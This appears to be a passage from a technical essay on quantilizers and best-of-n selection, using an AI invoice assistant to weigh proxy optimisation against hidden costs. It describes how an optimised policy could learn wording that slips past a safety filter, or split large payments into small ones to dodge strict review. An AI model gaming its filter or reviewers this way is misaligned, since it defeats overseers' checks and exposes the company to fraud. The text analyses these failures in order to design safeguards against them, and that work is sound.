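Sorting decisions by stakes gives the optimiser something new to exploit. Suppose a filter blocks invoice drafts in which it detects a promise to pay, and catches 90% of these promises. The base cost of the remaining drafts falls from 50 cents to 5 cents. If the company concludes that invoices are now safe enough for best-of-100, the disguised promises that the filter missed still score highest and appear in about 1% of replies. The expected hidden cost is then almost €5, ten times what the clerks cause without a filter.

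The problem gets worse if the score rewards making a decision look minor, perhaps because replies that need no review go out faster. A policy could then learn during training to use wording that the filter misses. Raising disguised promises from one draft in 10,000 to one in ten takes only 0.6 nats of KL divergence and would cost €50 per reply. Splitting a large decision into smaller ones has a similar effect. If the strict setting applies only to payments above €1,000, ten payments of €500 to one supplier all count as minor.

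The company should therefore estimate the stakes before the assistant writes anything, using facts that neither the assistant nor the sender controls. These could include the assistant's permission to make payments, the total already promised to the supplier, and whether the bank could recover the money. The wording of the message is a poor guide because a fraudster can make an invoice look routine. The company should also keep the stakes estimate out of the proxy score.

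### When no setting is acceptable

On €50,000 invoices, even imitation has a hidden cost of €50 per reply, while the average benefit is €1.10. No choice of q, n or β can make the benefit exceed the cost.

A better reference distribution could make imitation break even on these invoices if it reduced unchecked promises to about one in 45,000. The company could train the assistant only on replies that an auditor has checked, or start from a model with safety training. It would then have to measure k again, because training that removes recognised harms may make others more common. An auditor who keeps only tidy replies might also discard the dull ones that ask a supplier to confirm its bank details.

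Human approval works best when people review only the replies that matter. On ordinary €500 invoices, suppose one reply in twenty authorises a payment, a check costs €2, and the reviewer catches 90% of bad promises. Checking those replies costs an average of 10 cents per message and cuts the hidden cost at q = 0.1 from €5 to 50 cents. The company ends up with about €1.41 per reply, compared with 60 cents from unreviewed imitation, so review makes the stronger setting worthwhile again. This assumes that rejections are rare. If the reviewer rejected four replies in five and the assistant kept redrafting, it would submit five drafts on average, and up to five times as much harm could get through.

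The remaining option is for the assistant to decline and leave the decision to a person. This can also do harm, since an unanswered invoice may lead to a late fee. Designers can't rely on including "ask a colleague" among the possible replies, because a quantilizer with a small q would drop it along with other low-scoring replies. The rule for declining therefore has to apply before the assistant compares scores.
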